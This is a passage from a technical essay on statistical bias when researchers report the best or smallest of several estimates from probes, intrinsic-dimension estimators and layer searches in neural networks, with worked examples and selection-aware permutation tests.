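The argument doesn't extend to differences between two losses. Pimentel and colleagues also trained probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine which word they came from, so they must carry at least as much information about the tag as the fastText vector does. Yet in Turkish the loss was 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText, an apparent gain of −0.13 bits from context. Both losses are upper bounds, and the one for BERT was looser. Subtracting one upper bound from another gives a number that can be too high or too low. (The lower loss is still useful, because by the same reasoning 0.23 is also an upper bound on the conditional entropy for BERT.)

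### The dispute over the best-performing probe

The advice contradicted an established preference for simple probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the activations or has just learned the task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag. The *control task* is to predict these tags, which a probe can learn to do only by memorising them. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

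On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The network was therefore only 0.1 points more accurate at tagging but much better at memorising, and its selectivity was 4.5 points against 26.0 for the linear probe. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but it was more selective on the second, 31.4 points against 26.0.

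Pimentel and colleagues replied that a probe can learn the task only from information in the activations, so learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. They also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes memorising its words. But they also proved that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations determine the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Under their own approach, a perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and nothing about the model. They concluded that researchers should try to define how *easily* a probe can extract the information.

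Later the same year, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, accepted that we learn nothing about the activations by maximising accuracy alone. Choosing the simplest probes also failed, because it ranked vectors that only identify the word, and even random vectors, above BERT almost every time. They proposed reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measured how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, so a probe scores better if it learns from few examples.

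Control tasks have had problems too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite ranking. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task.

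Still, most recent work restricts the probe or adds a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) subtracts a control probe's AUROC from each real probe's AUROC. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions, and keeps linear ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) allows nonlinear probes but calls for a principled restriction on them, because a flexible enough probe can produce a positive result through its own power.

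The strongest evidence for a restriction comes from a related method. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Pimentel and a fourth colleague (2025) studied tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm. These tests learn a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing the activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map's complexity is unlimited. In one experiment, even language models with random, untrained weights matched perfectly.

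Pimentel and colleagues were right that the lowest expected loss gives the best bound on mutual information, but most researchers aren't trying to measure mutual information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a linear probe as addressing the more specific question of whether information is linearly decodable. The target is then the lowest expected loss that any linear probe can reach. No linear probe's expected loss can be below that target, so choosing the lowest is still correct as long as every probe on the ladder is linear. A neural network's loss can fall below the target even with unlimited data, so the argument fails if the ladder includes one.

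### When the bounds are noisy

A measured loss is an average over a limited number of test examples, so it can fall below the conditional entropy even though the expected loss can't. Suppose the conditional entropy is 0.40 bits and ten trained probes all have an expected loss of 0.42 bits. If the loss on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, each probe's measured loss on 400 test examples has a standard error of 0.04 bits.

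A researcher who reports a loss below 0.40 is claiming more information than the activations contain. With normal errors, one probe's measured loss is below 0.40 in 31% of samples. If the ten probes' errors are independent, the smallest loss averages 0.358, because of the shortfall derived earlier, and is below 0.40 in 97.5% of samples. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the smallest loss averages 0.389 and is below 0.40 in about 62% of samples.

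One way to avoid selection bias is to pick the probe with the lowest loss and measure its loss again on fresh test data. Whichever probe is picked, its expected loss is at least 0.40, and the new measurement has no selection bias. Pimentel and colleagues did this: they trained 50 probes for each estimate, chose the one with the lowest loss on validation data, and reported its loss on test data. A single measurement still has random error, so getting an upper limit that is too low at most 5% of the time requires adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss.

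The other repair uses the same data for choosing and reporting but widens the margin. Chernozhukov and colleagues add a multiple of the standard error to each estimated bound, then take the minimum. With ten probes, a multiple of 2.58 gives each adjusted bound a 0.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that any is too low is at most 5%, however the estimates are correlated.

| Reported number | Average, independent errors | Average, correlation 0.75 |
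|---|---|---|
| Smallest of ten losses | 0.358 | 0.389 |
| Chosen probe on 400 fresh examples, plus margin | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Smallest of ten losses after adding the wider margin | 0.461 | 0.492 |

In this example the two repairs give similar limits, but the fresh test set needs another 400 examples. If the researcher had only the original 400 and used half of them to choose, the limit from the first repair would average 0.513. The wider margin would then be the better option, and calculating its multiple from the actual correlation would improve it further.

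Adding the margins before taking the minimum matters when some rungs are noisier than others. Suppose one estimated bound is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.10, and another is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.01. With two rungs, the margin is 1.96 standard errors. Adding it gives 0.55 and 0.40, so the limit comes from the more precise estimate. A researcher who picked the smaller estimate first would be left with the noisier one. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), which applies the method to bounds on causal effects, adds that the standard error of the selected bound does not account for uncertainty in the bounds that were not selected.

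For a best guess instead of a limit, Chernozhukov and colleagues use a smaller multiple, chosen so that in large samples the estimate is at or above the lowest true bound at least half the time. They settle for this because, in general, no unbiased estimator of the lowest bound exists.

### Reporting the estimate that works against the claim

The minimum can also be a fair choice when not all the estimates are upper bounds, if the researcher is claiming that the quantity is large, because the smallest estimate gives that claim the least support. The expected minimum is never above the expected value of any of the estimates, so it can't overstate the truth on average as long as at least one of them isn't biased upwards.

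The same reasoning applies to confidence limits. If one rung has a valid 95% lower limit, the smallest of all the rungs' lower limits is also valid, because it can't be higher than the valid one. No correction for the number of rungs is needed, since adding rungs can only lower the reported limit or leave it unchanged. But if every rung is biased upwards, the smallest estimate may still be too high. And if the claim is that the quantity is small, for instance that activations have a low intrinsic dimension, reporting the minimum biases the result towards the claim.

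With probes, the lowest loss gives the *highest* estimate of information. Reporting the lowest loss is therefore not conservative when a researcher claims that the activations carry a lot of information, and the researcher has to rely on the bound and one of the two repairs.

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, argues that the bias in a set of mutual-information estimates runs in a safe direction. The paper is about vision-language-action models, which turn an image and an instruction into a robot's movements. It proves an inequality,

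$$\text{capability}+\text{robustness}\le\text{budget}.$$

Capability is the information the model's action carries about an expert's action. Robustness is the information shared by the model's actions before and after an attacker alters the image, minus the information the action carries about the alteration. The budget is the entropy of the expert's action plus the information the altered image retains about the original.

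Tai's estimates of capability differ widely between estimators. On four sets of robot tasks, with 5,000 samples each, a neural-network estimator called MINE gave 0.02 to 0.38 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and a histogram estimator gave 2.68 to 9.04. A nearest-neighbour estimator gave negative values on all four sets, which is impossible for mutual information. Tai reports that MINE and the histogram estimator rank the task sets in the same order, but the set with the lowest histogram value has the second-lowest MINE value.

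According to Tai, estimation error makes capability and robustness look too small, which inflates the *slack*, the budget minus their sum. Tai calls this direction "favorable" because a small measured slack would then be a real finding. That is correct if Tai is right about the direction of the error, since the true slack would be even smaller. But the measured slack is about 2,900 to 6,000 nats in the main analysis. Tai interprets a large slack as capacity that the model has failed to use, and the same bias exaggerates that capacity.

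Underestimating the left-hand side is also the wrong direction of error for testing the inequality, because it makes a violation harder to find. Tai handles one term correctly. The information about the alteration is subtracted, so replacing it with a smaller quantity raises the left-hand side and makes the test stricter. For robustness as a whole, however, Tai defends a lower substitute by arguing that it makes the inequality *easier* to satisfy.

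The paper reports no violations in 48 combinations of task set, attack strength and random seed on the main model. These checks could hardly have failed, whichever estimator Tai used. The model's action has seven parts with 256 options each, so it can carry at most $7\log 256=38.8$ nats. Capability and robustness therefore can't total more than 77.6 nats, while the estimated budget averaged at least 2,914 nats at every attack strength.

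The estimators also probably do not all err downwards. MINE estimates a lower bound in theory, but its estimate can exceed the true value if the network overfits its sample. The histogram estimator, which Tai describes as free of bias, has errors in both directions. Sorting actions into bins discards information, which lowers the estimate. Adding up the seven parts of the action separately can raise it, because two parts that always move together count twice. Small samples also raise it. The robustness estimates use 200 samples and a grid of 16 by 16 bins for each part. With these settings, two unrelated actions that filled the bins evenly would score about 2.6 nats in total, even after the standard correction that Tai applies. The reported robustness values are 0.88 to 1.53 nats. Real actions cluster in fewer bins, which reduces this error, but its size at 200 samples is unknown.

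A researcher can call the smallest estimate conservative only if they know the direction of each estimator's error at the sample size used, and whether the claim adds or subtracts the estimated term. On the task set where capability was highest, MINE gave 0.38 nats and the histogram gave 9.04. If a check on fresh data confirmed that MINE isn't biased upwards there, 0.38 nats minus a margin for random error would be a defensible lower limit on capability, whereas nothing comparable supports using 9.04.

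## Experiments in which the true value is known

A researcher can measure an estimator's bias directly by running it many times on data with a known true value and averaging the errors. Comparing estimators with one another is not enough, because they can agree and all be wrong. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) ran eight estimators on 100 samples, each of 2,000 points drawn at random from a 20-dimensional ball. Four of the eight averaged 14.1, 14.5, 14.6 and 14.9, which are close to one another but all more than 5 below the true dimension.

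Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux generated artificial data with a known true value. The alternative is to remove the signal from real data, so that no method can do better than chance.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, shuffled the tissue labels in two sets of gene-activity measurements so that the genes could no longer predict them. The colon data had 40 tumour and 22 normal samples, with 2,000 genes each, and the prostate data had 52 cancer and 50 normal samples, with 5,908 genes each. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time trained 124 variants of ten common classification methods. The variants differed in the number of genes, the statistic for choosing those genes, and settings such as the number of neighbours in the *k*-nearest-neighbours method. Each variant's score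 was its error rate under fivefold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the samples, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every sample has been tested.

| Error rate on shuffled labels | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner class | 35.5% | 49.0% |
| Guessing at random in the true proportions | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Median of all 2,480 results | 43% | 52% |
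| Median minimum, with gene selection fixed | 34% | 46% |
| Median minimum, all 124 variants | 31% | 41% |

The lowest of the 124 error rates was typically 12 percentage points below the median on the colon data and 11 points below it on the prostate data.

Tuning a single method could produce much of this drop. For *k*-nearest-neighbours on the prostate data, the median error was 52%. The best of three neighbour counts gave 50%, and the best combination of neighbour count, number of genes and gene statistic gave 43%. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the gene selection and chose mainly among methods, the median minimum was 34% on the colon data and 46% on the prostate data. They conclude that the choice of method contributes more to the bias than any of the tuning. The colon data support this, since the choice of method accounts for 9 of the 12 points. On the prostate data it accounts for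 6 of 11, so the two contributions are about equal.

Yousefi, Hua and Dougherty (2011), in *Multiple-rule bias in the comparison of classification rules*, gave a probabilistic analysis of the bias from comparing several classifiers on one data set. They objected that Boulesteix and Strobl had no true errors to compare their estimates with. This matters because a median over 124 variants is not the true error of the variant with the smallest estimate.

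The class sizes limit what the true errors can be. If a new sample's label has nothing to do with its genes, a classifier's true error depends only on how often it predicts each class. On the prostate data, where the classes are nearly equal, every classifier's true error is between 49% and 51%, so the median minimum of 41% is 8 to 10 points too low. On the colon data, the true error can be anywhere from 35.5%, for a classifier that always predicts a tumour, to 64.5%. The median minimum of 31% is therefore at least 4.5 points too low, and the exact gap depends on which variant had the smallest estimated error.

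This also weakens the conclusion about the choice of method. On the shuffled colon data, neural networks, support vector machines and nearest shrunken centroids had median errors of 36 or 37%, compared with 45% for *k*-nearest-neighbours and 46% for linear discriminant analysis. The first three probably did better because they mostly predicted the more common class. Choosing one of them lowers the true error as well as the estimate, so up to 7 of the 9 points could reflect a real difference between methods.

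Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated training sets with no difference between the classes. They tuned two classifiers by choosing the settings that minimised the cross-validated error, then estimated the true error on independent test data.

Boulesteix and Strobl's way of shuffling may have hidden some of the bias. They balanced every shuffle so that the new labels had almost no association with the original ones across the whole sample. If the new labels slightly match tissue type in the training part, they must therefore be slightly reversed in the test part. A classifier that learns to recognise tumours from the training part will then be wrong more than half the time on the test part. This probably helps explain why support vector machines had a median error of 57% on the prostate data, although their true error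 can't exceed 51%.

The prostate result is close to what theory predicts for independent error rates. If each of 102 predictions is equally likely to be right or wrong, an error rate has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. The lowest of 124 independent error rates would then be about 13 points too low on average, and the observed drop was 11 points. Because the variants share the same samples, one would expect a smaller drop. However, cross-validated error rates probably vary more than this calculation assumes, because one trained classifier makes all the predictions in a test fold and its mistakes tend to be correlated.

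With the true labels restored, the lowest error rate was 11% on the colon data and about 6% on the prostate data. Boulesteix and Strobl suggest reporting this minimum next to the median minimum from shuffled labels, so that the reader compares 11% with 31% rather than 50%.

They also reran the analysis with the true labels on random subsets containing 60 to 95% of the samples. The median minimum error rate stayed at 12 to 13% on the colon data and 5 to 6% on the prostate data, although classifiers trained on fewer samples should make more errors. Each classifier did get worse, but its estimated error also became noisier, which lowered the minimum by about as much. A researcher who plotted only the best result against sample size would wrongly conclude that extra samples made no difference.

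### How two dimension estimators work

Researchers can construct data with a known intrinsic dimension. To estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations, they most often use TwoNN (two nearest neighbours) or a maximum-likelihood estimator. Like GRIDE, both use ratios of distances between neighbouring points.

TwoNN starts by finding the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that the points are spread evenly over a flat $d$-dimensional region. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball whose radius is smaller by a factor $\rho$ has a fraction $\rho^{-d}$ of the volume, so

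$$P(r_2/r_1>\rho)=\rho^{-d}.$$

Therefore $\log(r_2/r_1)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The estimate is one divided by the average of these logarithms over all points. The original version fits a straight line to the sorted logarithms, which gives the same answer in large samples. The logarithms average 0.2 in five dimensions and 0.05 in twenty, where the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the first. Small distortions of the distances therefore matter more as the dimension rises. If the average is 0.062 instead of 0.050, the estimate falls from 20 to 16.

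The maximum-likelihood estimator uses $k$ neighbours of each point. Let $T_i$ be the distance to the $i$-th neighbour and $u_i=T_i/T_k$. By the same volume argument, the $k-1$ values of $u_i$ behave like independent draws with density $d\,u^{d-1}$. The logarithm of their joint density is, apart from a constant,

$$(k-1)\log d+(d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log u_i.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the value of $d$ under which the observed distances are most likely:

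$$\hat d=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log(T_k/T_i)}.$$

This is an estimate for one point, and the final estimate combines the results for all points.

### Tests on data of known dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of various dimensions, with 20 data sets for each dimension. Both estimators gave values that were too low, and the bias grew steeply as the true dimension rose. The bias remained when they changed the neighbourhood size in the maximum-likelihood estimator, and when they changed the number of coordinates in which they placed a 50-dimensional ball.

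Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tabulate the same pattern for balls of up to 20 dimensions. The figures below are averages over 100 samples of 2,000 points, with standard deviations in brackets.

| True dimension | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.76 (0.14) | 4.62 (0.02) |
| 10 | 8.96 (0.22) | 8.41 (0.04) |
| 20 | 16.17 (0.43) | 14.59 (0.06) |

The TwoNN estimate is 5% too low in five dimensions and 19% too low in twenty. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 8% too low in five dimensions and 27% too low in twenty, where the error is about 90 times the estimate's standard deviation. Repeating the analysis on fresh samples would therefore not reveal the error.

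The estimates for the ball are probably too low because the ball has an edge. With 2,000 points in a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is about 0.2 away in five dimensions and about 0.7 away in twenty. Half the volume of a 20-dimensional ball is within 3.4% of the radius from its surface, so a typical neighbourhood extends well past the edge, where there are no points. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes, which lowers the estimate. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux attribute the underestimate to curvature, which becomes more complicated as the dimension rises, but a ball is flat. Curvature does matter for the surface of a sphere, which has no edge, and there the maximum-likelihood estimate for 20 dimensions averaged 15.12.

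More data reduces this bias very little in high dimensions. The distance to a neighbour shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux went from 500 to 2,000 points, the standard deviation of the TwoNN estimates roughly halved, from 0.92 to 0.43, but their average rose only from 15.53 to 16.17. In practice, this bias behaves much like the fixed offsets that more data does not remove.

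Reporting the smallest estimate adds to TwoNN's bias, because both errors are downward. Suppose a researcher draws five separate samples of 500 points from the 20-dimensional ball, runs TwoNN on each and reports the lowest result. If the errors are normal, the lowest of five estimates averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the reported dimension averages 15.53 − 1.16 × 0.92 = 14.46. Of the total shortfall of 5.54, TwoNN's bias accounts for 4.47 and selection for 1.07. For the five-dimensional ball, where TwoNN averages 4.64 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the reported dimension averages 4.29 and selection accounts for about half of the shortfall.

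Reporting the lower of two different estimators' results adds bias mainly because the estimators have different averages. On samples of 2,000 points from the 20-dimensional ball, the maximum-likelihood estimate averages 1.58 below the TwoNN estimate, a gap far larger than their random errors. A researcher who reports the lower estimate therefore almost always reports the maximum-likelihood one, which is more biased, and gets an average of 14.59 instead of the 16.17 that TwoNN alone would have given.

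The same happens with neighbourhood sizes. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the size from 5 to 750 points in a sample of 1,000 from a five-dimensional sphere, and the maximum-likelihood estimate fell as the size increased. A researcher looking for the lowest estimate would therefore choose a neighbourhood containing most of the data, although the method assumes that neighbourhoods are small and flat.

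### Noise reverses the direction

If every estimator is too low, the largest estimate is closest to the true value, just as the smallest is closest when every estimator is too high. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux show that the direction of the error isn't reliable for intrinsic dimension, so this rule can't be relied on there. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate of points from the five-dimensional ball of radius 1 in ten-dimensional space.

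| Estimator | Average without noise | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 5.00 | 9.61 |
| DanCo | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| CA-PCA | 4.93 | 9.99 |
| TwoNN | 4.76 | 8.25 |
| TLE | 4.76 | 6.58 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.62 | 6.53 |
| Wasserstein | 4.56 | 7.06 |
| MADA | 4.54 | 6.14 |

Local PCA counts the directions in which a point's neighbours vary substantially, and CA-PCA does the same with a correction for curvature. MADA compares two neighbour distances, much as GRIDE does, and TLE also uses the distances between the neighbours themselves. The Wasserstein estimator measures how quickly two random samples become more alike as their size increases. DanCo compares distances and angles in the data with those in simulated data.

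Without noise, no estimator averages above 5, and the highest are the most accurate. Adding noise raises all eight averages above 5, which makes the lowest the most accurate. Noise spreads the points in all ten directions, so the data look ten-dimensional at short distances. Extra data make this worse by bringing the neighbours closer together. With noise, TwoNN averages 7.52 on 500 points and 8.25 on 2,000. A researcher who doesn't know how large the noise is relative to the distances between activations can't tell whether the highest or lowest estimate is safer to report.

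Results on real data are just as mixed. One standard test set has 698 images of a sculpted face, which differ in two camera angles and one lighting direction, so the expected dimension is 3. The lowest of the eight estimates, 3.49, was also the closest. For recordings of spoken letters, where the expected range is 16 to 22, the lowest estimate was 9.11 and the highest was 54.22. The expected dimension of the face images follows from how they were made, but the range for the recordings is itself an estimate, so agreement with it is weaker evidence.

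### Choosing a neighbourhood size without knowing the truth

When the true value is known, a tester can search for the setting that comes closest to it. On the five-dimensional sphere, DanCo was most accurate with about seven neighbours. Such a search fairly shows the best a method can do, but it overstates how well the method will do for someone who can't check the answer. If five unbiased settings are equally accurate and have independent normal errors, each misses the truth by 0.80 standard errors on average, while the closest of the five misses by only 0.22. A benchmark that scores each method at its best-fitting setting therefore favours methods with many settings, even if no setting is better than the others. Using one fixed setting for all the test data avoids this bias.

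Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux propose a rule that doesn't use the true value. It orders the estimates by neighbourhood size and computes the standard deviation of each three consecutive estimates. If the largest standard deviation is more than 1.25 times the smallest, the rule selects the three most stable sizes. Otherwise it averages the estimates over all sizes.

The cutoff of 1.25, which Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux say they chose heuristically, is not very convincing. The standard deviation of three numbers varies a lot by chance, so among about eight sets of three, the largest standard deviation will nearly always exceed the smallest by at least 25%. The rule will then pick three sizes even where there is no real plateau.

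Stable estimates can also be wrong. The estimates for the 20-dimensional ball average 14.59, even though the neighbourhood sizes were selected by this rule. The rule prevents a researcher from choosing a neighbourhood size because it gives a low estimate, but it can't correct a bias that affects the estimates at every neighbourhood size.

### Removing an estimator's own bias

Some biases are simple enough to calculate. Under ideal conditions, the sum in the maximum-likelihood formula adds up $k-1$ independent exponential variables with mean $1/d$. The average of the estimate at a single point is then

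$$E[\hat d]=d\,\frac{k-1}{k-2}.$$

With five neighbours the estimate is 33% too high on average, and with twenty it is 5.6% too high. Multiplying the estimate by $(k-2)/(k-1)$ removes this bias exactly, and averaging the logarithms over all points before dividing almost removes it. Neither step corrects errors caused by edges, curvature or noise.

DanCo corrects for the harder biases by simulation. For each candidate dimension, it generates as many points as the real data has, spread evenly in a ball, and computes the same summaries of distances and angles for both sets. Its estimate is the dimension whose simulated summaries are closest to the real ones. If the distances in a 20-dimensional ball make a naive estimate too low, the simulated distances do too, so the error cancels. On test data from 20-dimensional balls, with 2,000 points, DanCo's estimates averaged 19.98, compared with 14.59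 for maximum likelihood.

That test is ideal for DanCo because the test data and the simulated data come from the same distribution. But on a five-dimensional sphere, its estimates averaged 6.54. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew the points of the 20-dimensional ball from a skewed distribution instead of an even one, DanCo averaged 6.99 and TwoNN 6.48. The best of the eight estimators, CA-PCA, reached only 13.84. A correction based on artificial data is therefore reliable only to the extent that those data resemble the activations.

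### What is known about activations themselves

Schulte and Rügamer use a theorem to check dimension estimates on real networks. Most network layers are *Lipschitz*, which means they stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Inputs close to a given input therefore have outputs close to its output. As the radius shrinks, the share of points within it can't fall faster around the output than around the input. So such a layer can't increase the dimension, for example by turning a curve into a surface.

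Estimated dimensions increase in the early layers of many networks. For image networks whose layers meet the condition, the bias must therefore differ between layers. Comparing layers requires a bias that stays about the same, although researchers often defend low estimates as lower bounds that still allow comparisons.

The argument is weaker for language models. Schulte and Rügamer used the activations at the final word-piece of 10,000 prompts, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Each layer computes these activations from the previous layer's activations at every position in the prompt, not only the final one. They can therefore gain new variation from the rest of the prompt, so the theorem does not rule out a rise in their dimension.

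Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the strict intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer. The model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts are countable, and any countable set of points has dimension zero. This true value isn't useful for judging an estimator, because the strict definition concerns ever smaller distances, whereas researchers want to know how activations are arranged at the distances their samples can resolve. No one knows the true dimension at those distances.

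### The participation ratio is a different quantity

In the same three language models, the estimated dimension rose and fell across layers together with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over linear directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension estimates may largely reflect this spread. A common summary of the spread is the *participation ratio*. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances along the principal directions of the data, it equals

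$$P=\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\cdots}.$$

When the variance is spread equally over ten directions and is zero in the others, the participation ratio $P$ is 10. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle describes each of them, but a participation ratio of 2, because they vary equally in two directions. Both values are correct, but they measure different quantities. If a set of estimators includes both the participation ratio and TwoNN, which estimates intrinsic dimension, the smallest estimate is not a reliable estimate of either quantity.

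The participation ratio has a downward bias of its own in small samples, and its cause is easy to find. Suppose that the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are independent and have a mean of zero. The usual calculation estimates the denominator by averaging $(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$ over all pairs, including the pairing of each activation with itself. Those self-pairings are much larger than the rest, so the denominator is too large and the ratio too small. For normally distributed activations with a reasonably large $P$, the result is approximately

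$$\hat P\approx\frac{nP}{n+P}.$$

With a true value of 100, a sample of 100 activations gives about 50 and a sample of 1,000 gives about 91.

Leaving out the self-pairings removes most of this bias. The average of $(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$ over pairs of different activations is an unbiased estimate of the denominator, and the average of $|x_i|^2|x_j|^2$ over the same pairs is an unbiased estimate of the numerator. Their ratio is nearly unbiased once the sample is large enough to estimate the denominator precisely. The correction doesn't require normal data or knowledge of the true value, but it requires independent activations, so they should come from different passages of text.

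## Permutation tests that repeat the selection

By shuffling tissue labels, Boulesteix and Strobl found out how low the smallest of 124 error rates falls when there is nothing to find. Researchers can do the same with their own data and turn the result into a significance test. For a study that reports the best of several layers, the steps are:

1. Run the analysis on the real labels, trying every layer and metric, and record the best score, $A_{\text{obs}}$.
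2. Shuffle the labels at random, so that they have no connection with the activations.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer and metric.
4. Record the best score from this run, whichever layer it comes from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times, with a new shuffle each time.
6. Compare $A_{\text{obs}}$ with the $B$ recorded scores $A_1,\dots,A_B$.

The recorded scores make up the *selection-aware null*, which is the distribution of the reported statistic when the search is real but the signal is not. The p-value is

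$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: A_b\ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible orders. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real order is no different from a shuffled one, so its best score is equally likely to have any rank among all $B+1$ scores. It comes first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. Boulesteix and Strobl's 20 shuffles, for example, could not have given a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. Researchers often also report the 95th percentile of the null distribution as a threshold that a result has to exceed.

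The researcher doesn't need to know how strongly the layers' errors are correlated. Each shuffle gives every layer the same labels, so the correlations carry over into the null distribution. The test does assume that, without a signal, every order of the labels is equally likely. If a study uses five prompts about each person, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by person rather than by prompt, because prompts about the same person aren't independent observations.

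Two shortcuts make the test too lenient. The first is to shuffle the labels only for the layer that scored best on the real labels. This gives the null distribution for the score of a single layer chosen in advance, but the reported score is the best of many. The second is to shuffle only once, which gives a single draw from the null distribution and so can't show where its upper end lies.

The full procedure can be slow. With 50 layers, fivefold cross-validation and 1,000 shuffles, a researcher has to fit 250,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, avoids most of this work by using ridge regression, whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. The matrix that turns labels into predictions depends only on the activations, so a computer can calculate it once and reuse it for every shuffle. With 24 layers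 and 1,000 texts in each of two sets, 1,000 shuffles then take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression doesn't allow this shortcut. (The study's own test uses a single number that the researchers fixed in advance, so it has no choice of layer to repeat.)

### Known and invented names in four Polish models

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran the full test on four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka wanted to know whether a model's activations, before it begins to answer, differ when the prompt names something familiar. The names came from four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), each with 42 well-known, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names. For people, the prompt was the Polish for "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka recorded the activations at the prompt's last token.

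Two measures describe how widely the activity in a layer spreads over its neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the total is $p_i=a_i^2/\sum_j a_j^2$. The *inverse participation ratio* is $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is high when a few neurons dominate. The *spectral entropy* is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is high when the activity is spread evenly. Brzezinka called these dispersion measures and reported the best AUROC over all layers and both measures. An AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7, because a measure that ranks the two groups backwards separates them equally well. Brzezinka also trained a probe at every layer and reported the best one.

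The results for known against invented athletes were as follows.

| Model | Layers | Best dispersion | Floor | Best probe | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32 | 0.946 | 0.701 | 0.991 | 0.726 |
| 4.5B | 60 | 0.984 | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.742 |
| 7B | 40 | 0.957 | 0.705 | 0.990 | 0.721 |
| 11B | 50 | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.997 | 0.730 |

The floors are the 95th percentiles of the selection-aware null. The paper's text gives 0.715 as the top of the range for dispersion, slightly above the highest value in its table. None of the 10,000 shuffles for dispersion or the 1,000 for the probe reached the observed score, so the p-values are about 0.0001 and 0.001. The p-values differ only because the tests used different numbers of shuffles. Across all four domains, the best dispersion score was between 0.95 and 1.00, and the best probe score was between 0.99 and 1.00. Every domain has the same number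 of names, so the floors for the other three should be similar.

Selection can't explain scores this high, but it raised the average best score on shuffled labels to around 0.65, well above chance. A single shuffle gave Brzezinka 0.62 to 0.64, which is typical of this null distribution and far too low to use as a threshold for real scores.

The effect of fixing the layer can be calculated. Without a signal, an AUROC for groups of $m$ and $n$ has a standard error of

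$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}},$$

which is 0.063 for two groups of 42. For one measure at one layer, the 95th percentile would therefore be $0.5+1.96\times0.063=0.624$, counting errors in both directions. The floor of 0.701 for the smallest model is 3.17 standard errors above 0.5. One useless measure gets that far with a probability of 0.0015, and the best of 34 independent ones does so 5% of the time. The model's 64 combinations of layer and measure thus behaved like about 34 independent measures. A researcher who picked the best of those and compared it with 0.624 would find a signal in meaningless labels 83% of the time.

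The same calculation gives 42, 53 and 66 independent measures for the models with 40, 50 and 60 layers. Each layer therefore counted as roughly one independent comparison, and the second dispersion measure added almost nothing. This fits Brzezinka's observation that the dispersion scores jump up and down from one layer to the next. Because the deeper models had more independent measures, their floors were slightly higher, by up to 0.012.

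### Choices that the null leaves out

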